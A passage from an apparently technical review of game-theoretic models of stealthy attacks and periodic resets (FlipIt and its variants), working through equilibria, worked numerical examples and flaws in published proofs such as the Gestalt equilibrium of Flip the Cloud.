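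The attacker's best response is also unknown for most schedules. Van Dijk and colleagues propose Greedy, a method that always picks the waiting time with the highest average benefit up to the next attack. *QFlip* (2019), which applies reinforcement learning to the attacker's problem, describes Greedy as the only earlier strategy of this kind for renewal schedules in general.

Greedy finds the best response to exponential resets but can fail against periodic ones. Suppose the defender resets every 12 days and an attack costs the equivalent of 1.5 days of control. With probability 1/8, the first attack comes less than 1.5 days before a reset. It then makes a loss, and Greedy never attacks again. But the attack also reveals the date of the last reset, so an attacker who knew the interval could attack profitably after every later reset.

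### Learning of a reset without attacking

A last-move attacker has to attack to learn anything, but a thief can learn of a reset just by checking a stolen password from time to time. *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, models an attacker who learns of each reset after a random delay, without making a move, and then decides whether to attack. If the defender resets again before the attacker notices the previous reset, the attacker misses its chance to attack between the two.

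Periodic resets remain a poor choice because the attacker can work out the interval even if it misses some resets. The time between any two resets it knows about is a multiple of the interval. If it has seen gaps of 12 and 18 days, for example, the interval must divide both, so it can't be longer than 6 days. Feng and colleagues therefore give the defender an exponential schedule. The attacker should then either strike as soon as it learns of each reset or never strike.

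They conclude that the attacker drops out if the average interval between resets is shorter than the attack cost plus the average delay. That would be correct for periodic resets and a fixed delay. But with exponential resets, when the attacker learns of a reset, the average wait for the next one is still a full interval. Suppose an attack costs 1.5, the delay averages 2 days and the defender resets just under every 3.5 days on average. An attacker who has just learned of a reset can expect almost 3.5 days of control for a cost of 1.5, so it will attack. To keep it out, the defender still has to reset every 1.5 days on average.

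The delay does help a defender who tolerates attacks. In this example, the system is safe for 2 days on average and then under the attacker's control for 3.5, so the defender has control 36 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues also add an insider, who can shorten the delay in return for payment from the attacker or lengthen it to protect the organization. Their results on when the insider changes sides depend on the same faulty formula.

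### Several machines and limited budgets

Periodic resets become useful again if it takes time to break in, even when the attacker sees every one of them. Ming Zhang, Zizhan Zheng and Ness Shroff analyze this case in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, for a defender with several machines. They make four main assumptions:

- The attacker sees every reset immediately and at no cost, and it always knows which machines it controls. The defender sees neither the attacks nor the state of the machines.
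- A break-in takes some time, and a reset during that time wipes out the attacker's progress. Resets take effect immediately.
- The defender can carry out only a limited number of resets per day across all machines. The attacker can work on only a limited number of machines at once, on average. Holding a captured machine takes no further effort.
- Control of one machine doesn't help with another, and both players know all the values, costs, attack times and budgets.

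By contrast, *FlipThem* links its resources, so that the attacker needs either all of them or just one to take over the system.

After a reset, the attacker should either attack immediately or leave the machine alone until the next reset. Attacking later takes the same effort and gives the attacker less time in control. The attacker therefore only has to choose the probability of attacking after each reset, and this probability may differ between machines.

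Each reset keeps the defender safe for as long as the next break-in takes. Resetting again sooner cuts that safe period short, so the defender has no reason to bunch its resets. Zhang and colleagues prove that resetting periodically and attacking immediately after each reset with a fixed probability are best responses to each other, even if the attacker may use everything it sees. Knowing the date of the next reset doesn't help the attacker, because it already starts as early as possible and every interval is the same length.

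Irregular intervals between resets can give the attacker useful information. If the defender switches between short and long intervals, and the length of one affects how long the next is likely to be, the attacker should use the last interval to predict the next and save its limited effort for intervals that are likely to be long.

### The simultaneous equilibrium

The first example is a single machine, with budgets large enough not to matter. The machine is worth 1 per day, a break-in takes 2 days and costs 1.5, and a reset costs 1. The attacker gains from attacking after a reset if the interval between resets is longer than 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 days. A reset saves the defender 2 days of control if the attacker attacks and nothing otherwise, so it is worth its cost if the probability of an attack is at least 1/2. In equilibrium, the defender resets every 3.5 days and the attacker attacks after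 half of the resets. The attacker controls the machine 21 percent of the time and has a benefit of 0, while the defender's benefit is 0.5.

With several machines, the defender resets the ones where resets save the most, and the attacker targets the ones where it gains the most for each day of work. Zhang and colleagues find six types of equilibrium. The defender either uses its whole budget or has some left over. In each case, the attacker may run out of budget, attack after every reset, or reach a point where further attacks would gain nothing.

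They prove that if attack times are fixed, at least one equilibrium always exists among strategies with periodic resets and immediate attacks. There may be several equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones. In their example, each of two machines is worth 1 per day, and the defender can make one reset every 3 days. The attacker can spend a fifth of its time on attacks. A break-in takes 2 days at the first machine and 1 day at the second.

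| | Resets | Attacks | Defender's loss per day | Attacker's benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both machines protected | each machine every 6 days | after 15% of resets at the first machine and 90% at the second | 1.02 | 0.3 |
| Second machine abandoned | first machine every 3 days | after 20–30% of resets at the first machine | 1.13–1.17 | 1 |

The defender's loss includes the cost of its resets. In the lower row, the attacker holds the second machine permanently after a single attack. The defender would prefer the equilibrium in which it protects both machines, but it can't get there by changing only its own strategy.

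### If the defender commits first

In a second version of the game, the defender announces its reset rates and the attacker responds. With a single machine, this has the same effect as announcing a periodic rate in *FlipIt*. If the defender commits to resetting slightly more often than once every 3.5 days, the attacker does not attack and the defender's benefit rises from 0.5 to almost 0.71.

When there are several machines, the attacker ranks them by profit per day of attack work and attacks them in that order until its budget runs out or attacking the remaining machines would be unprofitable. This sorts the machines into four groups.

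| Group | Resets | Attacks | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | yes | after every reset | the defender during each break-in, then the attacker until the next reset |
| D | yes | after some resets | the attacker part of the time, but less than in group F |
| E | yes | none | the defender |
| G | none | once | the attacker |

Group D never contains more than one machine, because the attacker's budget can run out at only one place on the list. To keep the attacker away from a machine, the defender only has to make attacking it less profitable than the attacks that already use up the attacker's budget, not unprofitable altogether. An attacker with little capacity is therefore much easier to deter from any one machine.

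The exact best strategy is hard to find because the defender has to choose the groups and the reset rates together. Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired, although finer steps take longer to compute.

In the paper's calculations with two machines, the defender always did better by committing first than in a simultaneous equilibrium. In the simultaneous game, a larger attack budget can hurt the attacker when the defender has unused resets. In one setting, the first machine is worth 2 per day and the second 1. If the attacker can spend 10 percent of its time on attacks instead of 5, the defender resets about twice as often, and the attacker's benefit falls from 0.56 to 0.45 per day.

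With five machines worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per day, the best announced strategy depends on the attacker's budget, meaning how much it can do at once. Each break-in takes 2 days, every reset and every attack costs 1, and the defender can make one reset every two days. Against an attacker with a small budget, the defender spreads its resets over all five machines and resets the valuable ones more often. As the attacker's budget grows, the defender stops protecting the less valuable machines and concentrates on the others. The defender would need about two resets a day, four times its budget, to make attacks unprofitable on all five machines. Its actual budget is enough to do this only for the most valuable one.

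## Untargeted attackers and a discounted future

So far, the defender's only reason to reset has been that a particular attacker may be inside or on its way. The defender has also valued a day of control in ten years as much as a day now. The two models in this section each drop one of these assumptions, but the defender still cannot see intrusions.

### One targeted attacker and many untargeted ones

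In *Mitigating Covert Compromises*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags consider a system that attracts two kinds of intruders. A targeted attacker, such as a spy, puts a lot of effort into attacking one organization. Untargeted attackers spread malicious software widely, for example to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that may send spam. The two kinds do different damage, so the defender's losses add up if both are inside.

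The targeted attacker pays k_A to start a break-in, which takes a random amount of time with a known distribution. Untargeted attacks succeed at random moments at a constant rate, which the defender can't influence because it is one of a huge number of possible victims. A reset removes both kinds of intruder. As in the previous section's model with several machines, a reset also cancels an unfinished break-in, and the attacker sees every reset while the defender sees no intrusions.

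The targeted attacker's benefit is the value of its time in control minus the cost of its attacks. The defender loses whatever the intruders gain and also pays for its resets.

Here too, the targeted attacker should start right after a reset or not at all. The defender's best response is either to reset periodically or never to reset. A reset can prevent at most the damage that intruders would have done in the time they need to get back in. If a reset costs more than this, the defender never resets. Faster attacks of either kind shorten the time intruders need to get back in, so either kind, if fast enough, can make the defender stop resetting.

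In the main numerical example by Laszka and colleagues, a break-in takes 1 day on average and costs 1, with exponentially distributed break-in times. The first untargeted intrusion also comes 1 day after a reset on average. Each day of control is worth 1 to the targeted attacker and 0.1 to the untargeted ones. If the defender resets every l days and the targeted attacker starts after every reset, each kind of intruder has control for l − 1 + e^(−l) days per interval on average. The defender's loss per day is therefore

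[1.1 × (l − 1 + e^(−l)) + k_D] / l.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

k_D = 1.1 × (1 − (1 + l) e^(−l)).

When a reset costs 1, the solution is to reset every 4.01 days. Each attack then costs the targeted attacker 1 and gives it 3.03 days of control, so it attacks after every reset and gains 0.51 per day. The defender loses 1.08 per day, only slightly less than the 1.1 it would lose by never resetting.

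### When an equilibrium exists

Laszka and colleagues describe all equilibria of the simultaneous game in which the targeted attacker either attacks after every reset or never does. In the example, an attack is profitable only if resets are more than 1.84 days apart, which gives four ranges:

- If a reset costs less than about 0.055, the defender resets often enough because of the untargeted attacks alone to keep the targeted attacker away.
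- From 0.055 to 0.604, there is no equilibrium.
- From 0.604 to 1.1, the defender resets periodically and the targeted attacker starts a break-in after every reset.
- From 1.1 upward, the defender never resets, and the targeted attacker breaks in once and stays.

In the first range, the targeted attacker stays away even without a prior commitment. In *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags use an earlier version of the model to show that this can't happen without untargeted attackers. The defender would then have no reason to reset once the targeted attacker stayed away, just as in *FlipIt*.

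The second range has no equilibrium because each player's best response leads the other to change strategy. At a reset cost of 0.3, a defender that expects an attack after every reset will reset about once a day. At that rate attacking isn't worthwhile, so the attacker stays away. But the untargeted attacks alone don't justify the reset cost, so the defender stops resetting and the attacker returns.

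This cycle disappears if the attacker can decide at random after each reset whether to attack. Suppose the defender resets every 1.84 days, which makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and not, and the attacker has a 45 percent chance of starting a break-in after each reset. The defender's best interval is then exactly 1.84 days, so this is an equilibrium. Laszka and colleagues overlook this equilibrium in their proof, although their definition of the attacker's strategies allows random waiting times. The same construction works throughout the second range. The gap in their theorem therefore means only that the attacker has to randomize, as in the single-machine equilibrium in the previous section.

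An attacker can gain less from a more valuable system. At a reset cost of 1, the defender does not defend a system that is worth 0.9 per day to the targeted attacker, who then gets the full 0.9. If the system is worth 3 per day, the defender resets it every 1.2 days, and the attacker gets only 0.36.

### Announcing the interval

In the leader-follower version, the defender announces either a periodic schedule or that it won't reset. Laszka and colleagues prove that the defender only has to compare four options: no resets, the best interval if the attacker always attacks, the best interval if the attacker never attacks, and the longest interval that keeps the attacker away. The table shows the results in the example, with the coin-tossing equilibrium at a cost of 0.3.

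| Reset cost | Without an announcement | Defender's loss per day | Best announcement | Defender's loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | reset every 1.68 days, no targeted attacks | 0.08 | the same | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | reset every 1.84 days, attacks after 45% of resets | 0.46 | reset every 1.84 days, no targeted attacks | 0.22 |
| 1 | reset every 4.01 days, attacks after every reset | 1.08 | reset every 1.84 days, no targeted attacks | 0.60 |
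| 1.5 | no resets | 1.10 | reset every 1.84 days, no targeted attacks | 0.87 |
| 2 | no resets | 1.10 | no resets | 1.10 |

A defender that doesn't announce its schedule gives up at a reset cost of 1.1, while one that does keeps resetting up to a cost of about 1.93. Laszka and colleagues therefore advise defenders to commit publicly to a schedule instead of keeping it secret.

### Regular or random resets

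They also advise resetting at regular intervals. They note that this contradicts the lesson from *FlipIt* that a defender should be unpredictable if the attacker adapts to what it sees.

The two models give different results because their attackers see different things and act at different speeds. Random resets help against van Dijk and colleagues' last-move attacker, which acts instantly but has to guess when to strike. The attacker in Laszka and colleagues' model sees each reset as it happens, so it doesn't have to guess. The time it needs to break in is what protects the defender.

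Irregular intervals would even make it harder to keep this attacker out. With resets every 1.84 days, an attack gives the attacker an average of 1 day of control, which equals the attack's cost. If the defender alternated at random between intervals of 0.84 and 2.84 days, an attack would give 0.27 days of control in a short interval and 1.90 in a long one. The average would be 1.09 days, so attacking would be worthwhile again. The attacker gains more when an interval is a day longer, because the break-in has probably succeeded by then, than it loses when an interval is a day shorter.

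The advice depends on a break-in taking as long after a reset as before. If the attacker keeps a way back in that takes only minutes, a reset gives the defender almost no safe time. The defender would then do best to give up, and randomizing wouldn't help.

### When control now is worth more than control later

Merlevede and colleagues return to *FlipIt*, with immediate attacks and two players who learn nothing during play, but they discount future gains and costs by a constant factor per day. If control tomorrow is worth 42 percent of control today, the discount rate r is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87 per day. They scale benefits so that permanent control at no cost is worth 1.

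If both players use exponential schedules and have discount rates r_D and r_A, the benefits are

- 1 − f_A/(f_A + f_D + r_D) − k_D f_D for the defender
- f_A/(f_A + f_D + r_A) − k_A f_A for the attacker.

Discounting gives the same average as ending the game at a random moment, with a constant chance r of ending per unit of time, and counting only who has control at that moment. The fractions follow because the most recent event before the end is an attack, a reset or the start of the game, with probabilities in the ratio f_A to f_D to r, and the attacker has control only if it was an attack. The start of the game therefore works like an additional reset that costs nothing.

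The defender's initial control adds nothing without discounting, but with discounting it covers the most valuable period. A defender that never resets and has a discount rate of 0.87 still gets 0.92 if the attacker strikes every 13 days on average. The attacker has to pay for an early attack to gain control while the system is worth most.

This makes new kinds of equilibria possible. The defender may leave the system alone while the attacker keeps attacking, or neither player may ever move, but there is still no equilibrium in which only the defender moves. There can be up to three equilibria if both players use exponential schedules or both use periodic ones, compared with one in undiscounted periodic *FlipIt*. At least one always exists, because each player's benefit changes continuously with both players' rates and has diminishing returns in that player's own rate.

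The next table shows an example by Merlevede and colleagues with three equilibria in exponential schedules. The defender is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.42 per day, while the attacker's is 0.995. A reset costs 0.16 and an attack costs 0.75.

| Resets, on average | Attacks, on average | Defender's benefit | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | every 13 days | 0.92 | 0.88 |
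| every 28 days | every 5.2 days | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| every 4.3 days | every 3.1 days | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Both players prefer the first equilibrium, because the defender cares mostly about the first days and the attacker about the long run. But if the attacker expects frequent resets, it attacks often, which makes the resets worthwhile. Merlevede and colleagues also give a periodic example with three equilibria. They list the defender's benefit in the equilibrium without resets as 0 and conclude that the defender prefers a different one. But their formula gives 0.94, so both players again prefer the equilibrium without resets.

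Neither player moves if an attack costs at least 1/r_A, the discounted value of holding the system forever. At a discount rate of 0.1 per day, this is 10 days of control. No schedule or information could then make an attack profitable. Merlevede and colleagues consider this outcome essential to a realistic model, since most attackers leave most systems alone. Without discounting, no attack cost is high enough to deter attacks on an undefended system.

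### Why periodic schedules lose their advantage

Discounting invalidates van Dijk and colleagues' result that periodic schedules beat all irregular renewal schedules with the same rate. Merlevede and colleagues prove that, against exponential resets, a periodic attacker still does better than an exponential one with the same rate. But they regard part of this advantage as unfair, because a periodic schedule with a random start makes its first move after half an interval on average, while an exponential schedule takes a full interval on average. An attacker who discounts the future benefits from the earlier start.

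Suppose the defender resets every 4 days on average on an exponential schedule, an attack costs 0.5 and the attacker's discount rate is 0.25 per day. The attacker's best results with four types of schedule are:

| Attack schedule | Attacker's benefit |
|---|---|
| exponential | 0.25 |
| periodic with a random start | 0.38 |
| one attack immediately, then exponential | 0.42 |
| one attack immediately, then every 2.8 days | 0.50 |

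Equal intervals are still best, but starting at a random time lowers the defender's payoff. Merlevede and colleagues exclude attacks at time 0 because the game would have no sensible outcome if both players could move then.

In a sequel, *Time-Dependent Strategies in Games of Timing*, Merlevede and colleagues study schedules in which moves become less frequent over time. The player moves each time the system has produced another fixed share of its total discounted value. At a discount rate of 0.1 per day, a player that moves five times might do so after about 1, 3.6, 6.9, 12 and 23 days. The expected number of moves is finite, whereas a player on an ordinary periodic schedule keeps moving forever.

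If gains and costs shrink at the same rate, however, the defender has little reason to slow down, because the cost of a later reset falls in proportion to what it saves. Slowing down makes more sense if only the gains shrink, as in the sequel's example of a key or token that expires on a fixed date. Near that date, a reset costs as much as before but protects very little.

### Would the defender keep to its schedule?

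Discounting also makes it possible to test whether a defender would stick to its plan. In undiscounted *FlipIt*, the test is too easy to pass, because nothing a player does over a limited time changes its average benefit.

A plan is time-consistent if a player who has followed it so far still wants to continue when reconsidering it later, much as in the everlasting equilibrium of the first section. De Zeeuw (2024) explains in *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* that a single decision-maker's optimal plan is always time-consistent, which the mathematician Richard Bellman called the principle of optimality. De Zeeuw also covers games in which each player chooses a plan that depends only on time. A Nash equilibrium in such plans is time-consistent too, because each player takes the other's plan as fixed and so faces an ordinary optimization problem.

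A blind defender learns nothing about the attacker during the game, so any change it would want to make on day 100 could have been part of the original schedule.

The argument holds only if the defender could originally choose any schedule it might later prefer. Merlevede and colleagues let players choose only a constant rate, so the argument fails in their game. In the third equilibrium of the example, the defender resets every 4.3 days on average. It resets this rarely because it starts out in control. Later, the attacker has control 58 percent of the time. If the defender could choose a new constant rate at a typical later moment, it would reset every 0.9 days, and its benefit after that moment would rise from 0.38 to 0.46.

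If the defender can choose any schedule, the problem disappears. Against the same attacks, the best schedule has its first reset after 1.4 days and another one every 1.4 days, for a benefit of 0.78 instead of 0.73. Whenever the defender reconsiders, it knows when it last reset, and the best time for the next reset is still 1.4 days after that. (This is only a best response, since an attacker that could predict these dates would change its own schedule.)

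The other requirement is that the defender's later preferences agree with its earlier ones. They do under exponential discounting, because the relative weight of two days depends only on how far apart they are. But people often resist a short delay now and don't mind the same delay in the future, as Dimitri and van Eijck point out in *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*.

Suppose a defender weights costs and savings t days away by 1/(1 + t)², and a reset costs 1 on the day and saves 1.5 the day after. On day 0, the defender judges a reset on day 10 worthwhile, because the weighted saving of 1.5/144 is more than the weighted cost of 1/121. On day 10, the defender skips the reset because the cost is now 1 and the weighted saving is 1.5/4, although it has learned nothing since day 0.

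If the weights fall more slowly, as with 1/(1 + t), the total value of the system is infinite. Merlevede, Johnson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* that the equilibrium conditions are then the same as without discounting.

Like everlasting equilibrium, time consistency is weaker than subgame perfection. De Zeeuw gives a two-player, two-stage example in which the first choices determine the second game. If both players fix their plans at the start, they reach an equilibrium with costs of 3 and 2, and neither wants to change course. But if they can see which game they have reached and choose again, the first player does better by steering toward a different second game, because the other player will respond to it. Both end up with a cost of 4. A blind defender can't respond this way, so the attacker can't exploit its response.

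### When the announcement has done its work

By contrast, an announced schedule depends only on time, and De Zeeuw notes that a leader's plan of this kind is time-inconsistent. This result strongly influenced economics through Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977).

Their proof needs only two periods. A government announces policies for both, and people make decisions in the first period that depend on what they expect in the second. When the government plans ahead, it accounts for how its second-period policy affects these early decisions. By the second period, the decisions have already been made and the policy can no longer affect them, so the best policy is usually different from the one the government announced.

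Kydland and Prescott give patents as one example. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would do better to let everyone use it. An announced reset schedule has the same problem, because once the attacker has stayed away, the defender would do better to skip the resets.

In the example by Laszka and colleagues, with a reset cost of 1, the defender announces that it will reset every 1.84 days and loses 0.60 per day, almost all of it the cost of resets. If the targeted attacker has gone for good, the defender can stop resetting and lose only 0.10 per day to the untargeted attackers, so something has to hold it to its announcement.

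In this model, the attacker itself could punish a broken promise, because it sees every reset. It could stay away as long as the resets arrive on time, but attack once a reset is overdue and after every later reset. Breaking the promise would then raise the defender's average loss from 0.60 to at least 1.08, so a defender that doesn't discount the future would keep resetting even without a binding commitment. Laszka and colleagues don't find this equilibrium because they assume that the attacker ignores earlier resets when deciding how long to wait after the latest one. However, the attacker has little reason to cooperate, since it gets nothing in this equilibrium and 0.51 per day in the one where both players are active.

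At a reset cost of 0.05, the defender resets every 1.68 days because of the untargeted attacks, and would keep doing so even if it knew the targeted attacker had left. It therefore needs neither a binding promise nor a watchful attacker.

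## Does the Gestalt equilibrium always exist?

In *Flip the Cloud*, a device such as an unmanned vehicle takes commands from a cloud server and can't tell whether an attacker has captured it. Pawlick and colleagues model this situation as two linked games. In one, an attacker and a defender play *FlipIt* for control of the cloud. In the other, whoever has control sends the device a message, and the device decides whether to trust it.

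Each game affects the other. The attacker's share of control of the cloud, p, determines how risky it is for the device to trust a message. The device's response determines how much a day of control is worth to the attacker (v_A) and to the defender (v_D), and therefore how often each of them moves. (Dividing each player's move cost by its value of control gives the costs for the earlier *FlipIt* formulas.) In a Gestalt equilibrium, each game is in equilibrium given the outcome of the other. The device plays its best response to p, and playing *FlipIt* with the resulting values leads to the same p.

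Such a p may not exist. *Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick and colleagues) introduced the concept but solved it only for certain parameter values. *Strategic Trust in Cloud-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with an Application to Glucose Control* (Pawlick and Zhu) continued this work with a single cloud service and a medical application. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) extends the model to a device that uses several cloud services. It states that, under five assumptions, an equilibrium always exists and caps the probability of compromise, whatever attacks and resets cost. However, one step of the proof fails, and for some costs there is no equilibrium.

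### The five assumptions

A message is low-risk if it is close to what the device expected and high-risk if it differs by more than a set threshold. Whoever controls a service chooses which kind to send. The assumptions apply to each service separately:

- The attacker and the defender get nothing from a message that the device doesn't trust.
- Both gain from a trusted message. The attacker gains most from a high-risk message and the defender from a low-risk one. A trusted low-risk message is worth more to the defender than to the attacker.
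- The device does better to reject a high-risk message from an attacker.
- The device does better to trust a low-risk message from a defender.
- Trusting a low-risk message is better for the device than trusting a high-risk one, whoever sent it.

Pawlick and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that a sender's gain on one service doesn't depend on the messages or the device's decisions on other services.

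### The steps of the proof

The proof first narrows down the possible equilibria and then applies a theorem about fixed points.

1. The device can't ignore a service completely. If it did, control of the service would be worth nothing, and the attacker and the defender would both give up. The service would then be either always safe or always compromised, and according to the proof neither is consistent with an equilibrium.
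2. The attacker and the defender send the same kind of message. If the attacker sent a different kind, it would reveal itself and the device would stop trusting it.
3. When several equilibria of this kind are possible, the proof selects the one with trusted low-risk messages. Both senders prefer an equilibrium in which the device trusts them. If both could send trusted high-risk messages, only the defender would gain by switching to low-risk ones, so the device could infer that a sender who switched was the defender.
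4. The share p in the *FlipIt* equilibrium changes continuously with the ratio v_A/v_D.
5. For each p, the device's best responses produce a set of possible ratios v_A/v_D. The proof claims that this set is never empty and has no gaps, and that the graph of all these sets includes its own boundary.
6. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees an equilibrium.

The third step also gives the cap on p. Suppose the device gains 3 from trusting a low-risk message if the cloud is safe, loses 4.5 if it isn't, and gets 0 from ignoring the message. Trust is worthwhile when 3 × (1 − p) > 4.5 × p, which means p < 0.4. Pawlick and colleagues call this threshold p⋄. Above it, the device would ignore the cloud, which the first step rules out, so p can't be higher than p⋄ in any equilibrium.

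### What Kakutani's theorem requires

The theorem is easiest to picture in one dimension, using a square. The horizontal axis is the device's estimate of p. The vertical axis is the p that results after the device responds to this estimate and the attacker and the defender adjust their rates. An equilibrium is a point on the diagonal, where the estimate is correct.

An unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must cross the diagonal somewhere. But the curve can break at p⋄, where the device switches from trusting the cloud to ignoring it. Kakutani's theorem allows such jumps if a vertical line fills the gap. The device is indifferent at p⋄, so it can trust the cloud only some of the time, and the results of these mixed responses would form the line.

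The general theorem has the same conditions in any number of dimensions. The possible inputs must form a closed, bounded and convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each input must lead to at least one output, and the outputs for each input must also form a convex set. The graph must be closed, which means that it includes the end points of every jump.

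Pawlick and colleagues trace the ratio v_A/v_D, rather than p, through both games, but they need the same vertical line. They argue that partial trust gives each sender an average of its payoffs with and without trust, so the possible values have no gaps. They also argue that, by their second assumption, the ratio has no gaps either.

### Partial trust slows both sides equally

The first assumption contradicts that last step. A sender gets nothing when the device ignores its message, so if the device trusts half of the messages, v_A and v_D are both halved. This leaves p unchanged, because p depends only on the ratio of v_A to v_D and the ratio of the two move costs.

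To complete the example, let a day of trusted low-risk messages be worth 1 to the defender and 0.5 to the attacker, and let a day of trusted high-risk messages be worth 0.8 to the defender and 2 to the attacker. The device gains 1 by trusting a high-risk message from a safe cloud and loses 10 by trusting one from a compromised cloud. All five assumptions hold. The table shows the *FlipIt* equilibrium for an attack cost of 1 and two different reset costs.

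| Reset cost | Messages the device trusts | Resets | Attacks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | every 4 days | every 8 days | 0.25 |
| 1 | half | every 8 days | every 16 days | 0.25 |
| 2 | all | every 4 days | every 4 days | 0.5 |
| 2 | half | every 8 days | every 8 days | 0.5 |
| 2 | none | never | never | 0 |

With a reset cost of 1, full trust leads to p = 0.25. This is below 0.4, so the device is right to trust the cloud, and the combination is a Gestalt equilibrium.

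With a reset cost of 2, full trust leads to p = 0.5, so the device should ignore the cloud. But then control of the cloud is worth nothing, the attacker leaves, p falls to 0 and the device should trust the cloud again. Partial trust doesn't help, because the attacker strikes less often but the defender also resets less often, so p is 0.5 for every level of trust above zero. In the square, the curve is at 0.5 to the left of p⋄ and at 0 to the right, and the diagonal passes through the gap.

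This version of the model therefore has no Gestalt equilibrium. Dropping the selection rule in the third step doesn't produce one either. If both senders sent trusted high-risk messages, p would be 0.9, but the device trusts high-risk messages only if p is below about 0.09. A sender also can't mix the two kinds of message in equilibrium, because the device's responses never make the sender indifferent between them while the device still trusts the sender.

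The proof can't avoid the problem by using the pair v_A and v_D instead of their ratio. The pairs that result from partial trust form an unbroken line from no value to full value, but p is 0.5 everywhere on this line except at the end, where it drops to 0. The break therefore occurs in the fourth step instead of the fifth.

Pawlick and colleagues cite earlier work on a single cloud service for the details of several steps. The example also has only one service, so no proof of the single-service case can hold for all costs under the same five assumptions and the same *FlipIt* formula.

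### Where existence and the cap hold

For a single service, full trust is a Gestalt equilibrium if p, computed as if the device trusted every low-risk message, is at most p⋄. If p is higher, there is no equilibrium under the selection rule. In the example, p is a quarter of the ratio k_D/k_A for ratios up to 2, so an equilibrium exists as long as a reset costs no more than 1.6 times as much as an attack. At exactly 1.6, p is 0.4 and any positive level of trust is an equilibrium. Partial trust can be an equilibrium only at this ratio.

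The cap is therefore much weaker than it first appears. In an equilibrium, p never exceeds p⋄, but an equilibrium exists only where the *FlipIt* game alone already keeps p at or below p⋄. For higher cost ratios, the device's threat to ignore the cloud leads to a cycle, and the theorem does not cover how often the cloud is compromised during that cycle. *Control Challenges for Resilient Control Systems* (2020) presents the Gestalt equilibrium as a prediction of risk, but it can predict risk only where it exists.

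The first step of the proof also depends on the convention that the defender starts in control. This is why the *FlipIt* formula gives p = 0 when the cloud is worthless to both sides and nobody moves. But a single intrusion adds nothing to the attacker's average cost over unlimited time, so the attacker loses nothing by breaking in once. The defender then has no reason to reset a worthless cloud, and the device is right to ignore a cloud that is always compromised. No player gains by changing strategy, although p is 1. The formula excludes this outcome, but a real abandoned server could easily end up this way.

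### How to restore an equilibrium

Changing the first assumption slightly closes the gap. Most cloud providers have other customers, so a safe cloud is worth something to the defender even if one device ignores it. Suppose a safe cloud is worth 0.25 per day to the defender when the device ignores it and 1 when the device trusts it, while the attacker still gets 0 and 0.5 in those two cases. Less trust now reduces the attacker's value by a larger proportion than the defender's.

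With a reset cost of 2, the device trusts half of the low-risk messages in equilibrium. The attacker's value is then 0.25 and the defender's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The defender resets every 8 days, the attacker strikes every 10 days, and p is exactly 0.4. At this p, the device is indifferent between trusting a low-risk message and not trusting it, so it has no reason to change its behavior.

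This works at any reset cost. As the device's trust rises from none to full, the ratio v_A/v_D rises continuously from 0 to 0.5, and p rises with it. Either p stays at or below 0.4 even with full trust, or it reaches 0.4 at partial trust. In the second case the cap matters, because p would be 0.5 without the device's caution. The defender's other customers play a similar role to the untargeted attackers in the model of covert compromises.

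Even so, the device gains little from the cap. At p = 0.4, trusting a message is worth 3 × 0.6 − 4.5 × 0.4 = 0, the same as ignoring it. The device also has to ignore almost all messages if the cloud is worth very little to the defender without the device. If that value were 0.01 instead of 0.25, the device would trust only about 4 percent of messages.

The result is much worse if the attacker, rather than the defender, has another use for the cloud, such as copying data. When the device ignores the cloud, the defender no longer has a reason to reset, but the attacker still has a reason to break in. The attacker can then keep the cloud forever after one intrusion, and the device has no reason to start trusting it again.

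An announced commitment also solves the problem in the original example. Suppose the reset cost is 2, the defender commits to resetting slightly more often than every 4 days, and both the attacker and the device know this. As with an announced rate in *FlipIt*, the attacker drops out. The device then trusts the cloud fully, and the defender's benefit is almost 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If the device trusted the cloud without the announcement, the defender would reset about as often, but p would be 0.5 instead of 0.

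Pawlick and colleagues instead assume prior commitment both within the *FlipIt* game and between the two games, so the players in each game choose without knowing the result of the other. They also say that both *FlipIt* players know the rates because the formula for p is public. But the formula only computes p from two rates that are already known, and each player is told only its own value and cost, which isn't enough to work out the opponent's rate.

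### Several services

The same test works for several services. As long as the device trusts a service at least some of the time, the ratio of the two sides' values for that service and its p are the same as under full trust. An equilibrium with the *FlipIt* formula also requires some trust in every service, as the first step of the proof shows. So an analyst can compute every p under full trust and check whether, at those probabilities, the device would be willing to trust each service at least sometimes. If there is any service it wouldn't trust, no equilibrium exists under the selection rule.

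However, because the device combines the services' data, the threshold for one service depends on how likely the others are to be compromised. This makes the device's best response harder to compute, but partial trust still can't change any p.

Pawlick and colleagues also give an algorithm, which they recommend when the five assumptions don't hold. It starts with a guess for each p and for the messages each side sends. The senders and the device then adjust to each other until their strategies stop changing. The resulting values go into the *FlipIt* games, which produce a new p for each service. The process repeats until these probabilities also stop changing.

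They test it on four services with these costs:

| Service | Attack cost | Reset cost | Starting guess for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $200 | 0.2 |
| 2 | $800 | $100 | 0.4 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $50 | 0.6 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $30 | 0.15 |

The algorithm stops after four rounds. The attackers have some control of services 1 and 2, while services 3 and 4 are almost always safe.

The example is an easy case because every reset costs at most an eighth as much as an attack. If the services are worth less to the attackers than to the defenders, as the second assumption requires, every p is at most 1/16, or about 6 percent, at any level of trust.

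In the single-service example with a reset cost of 2, the same algorithm would never stop. A starting guess of 0.2 makes the device trust the cloud, which raises p to 0.5. The device then ignores the cloud, p falls to 0, and the next round returns p to 0.5.

### Simulated vehicles

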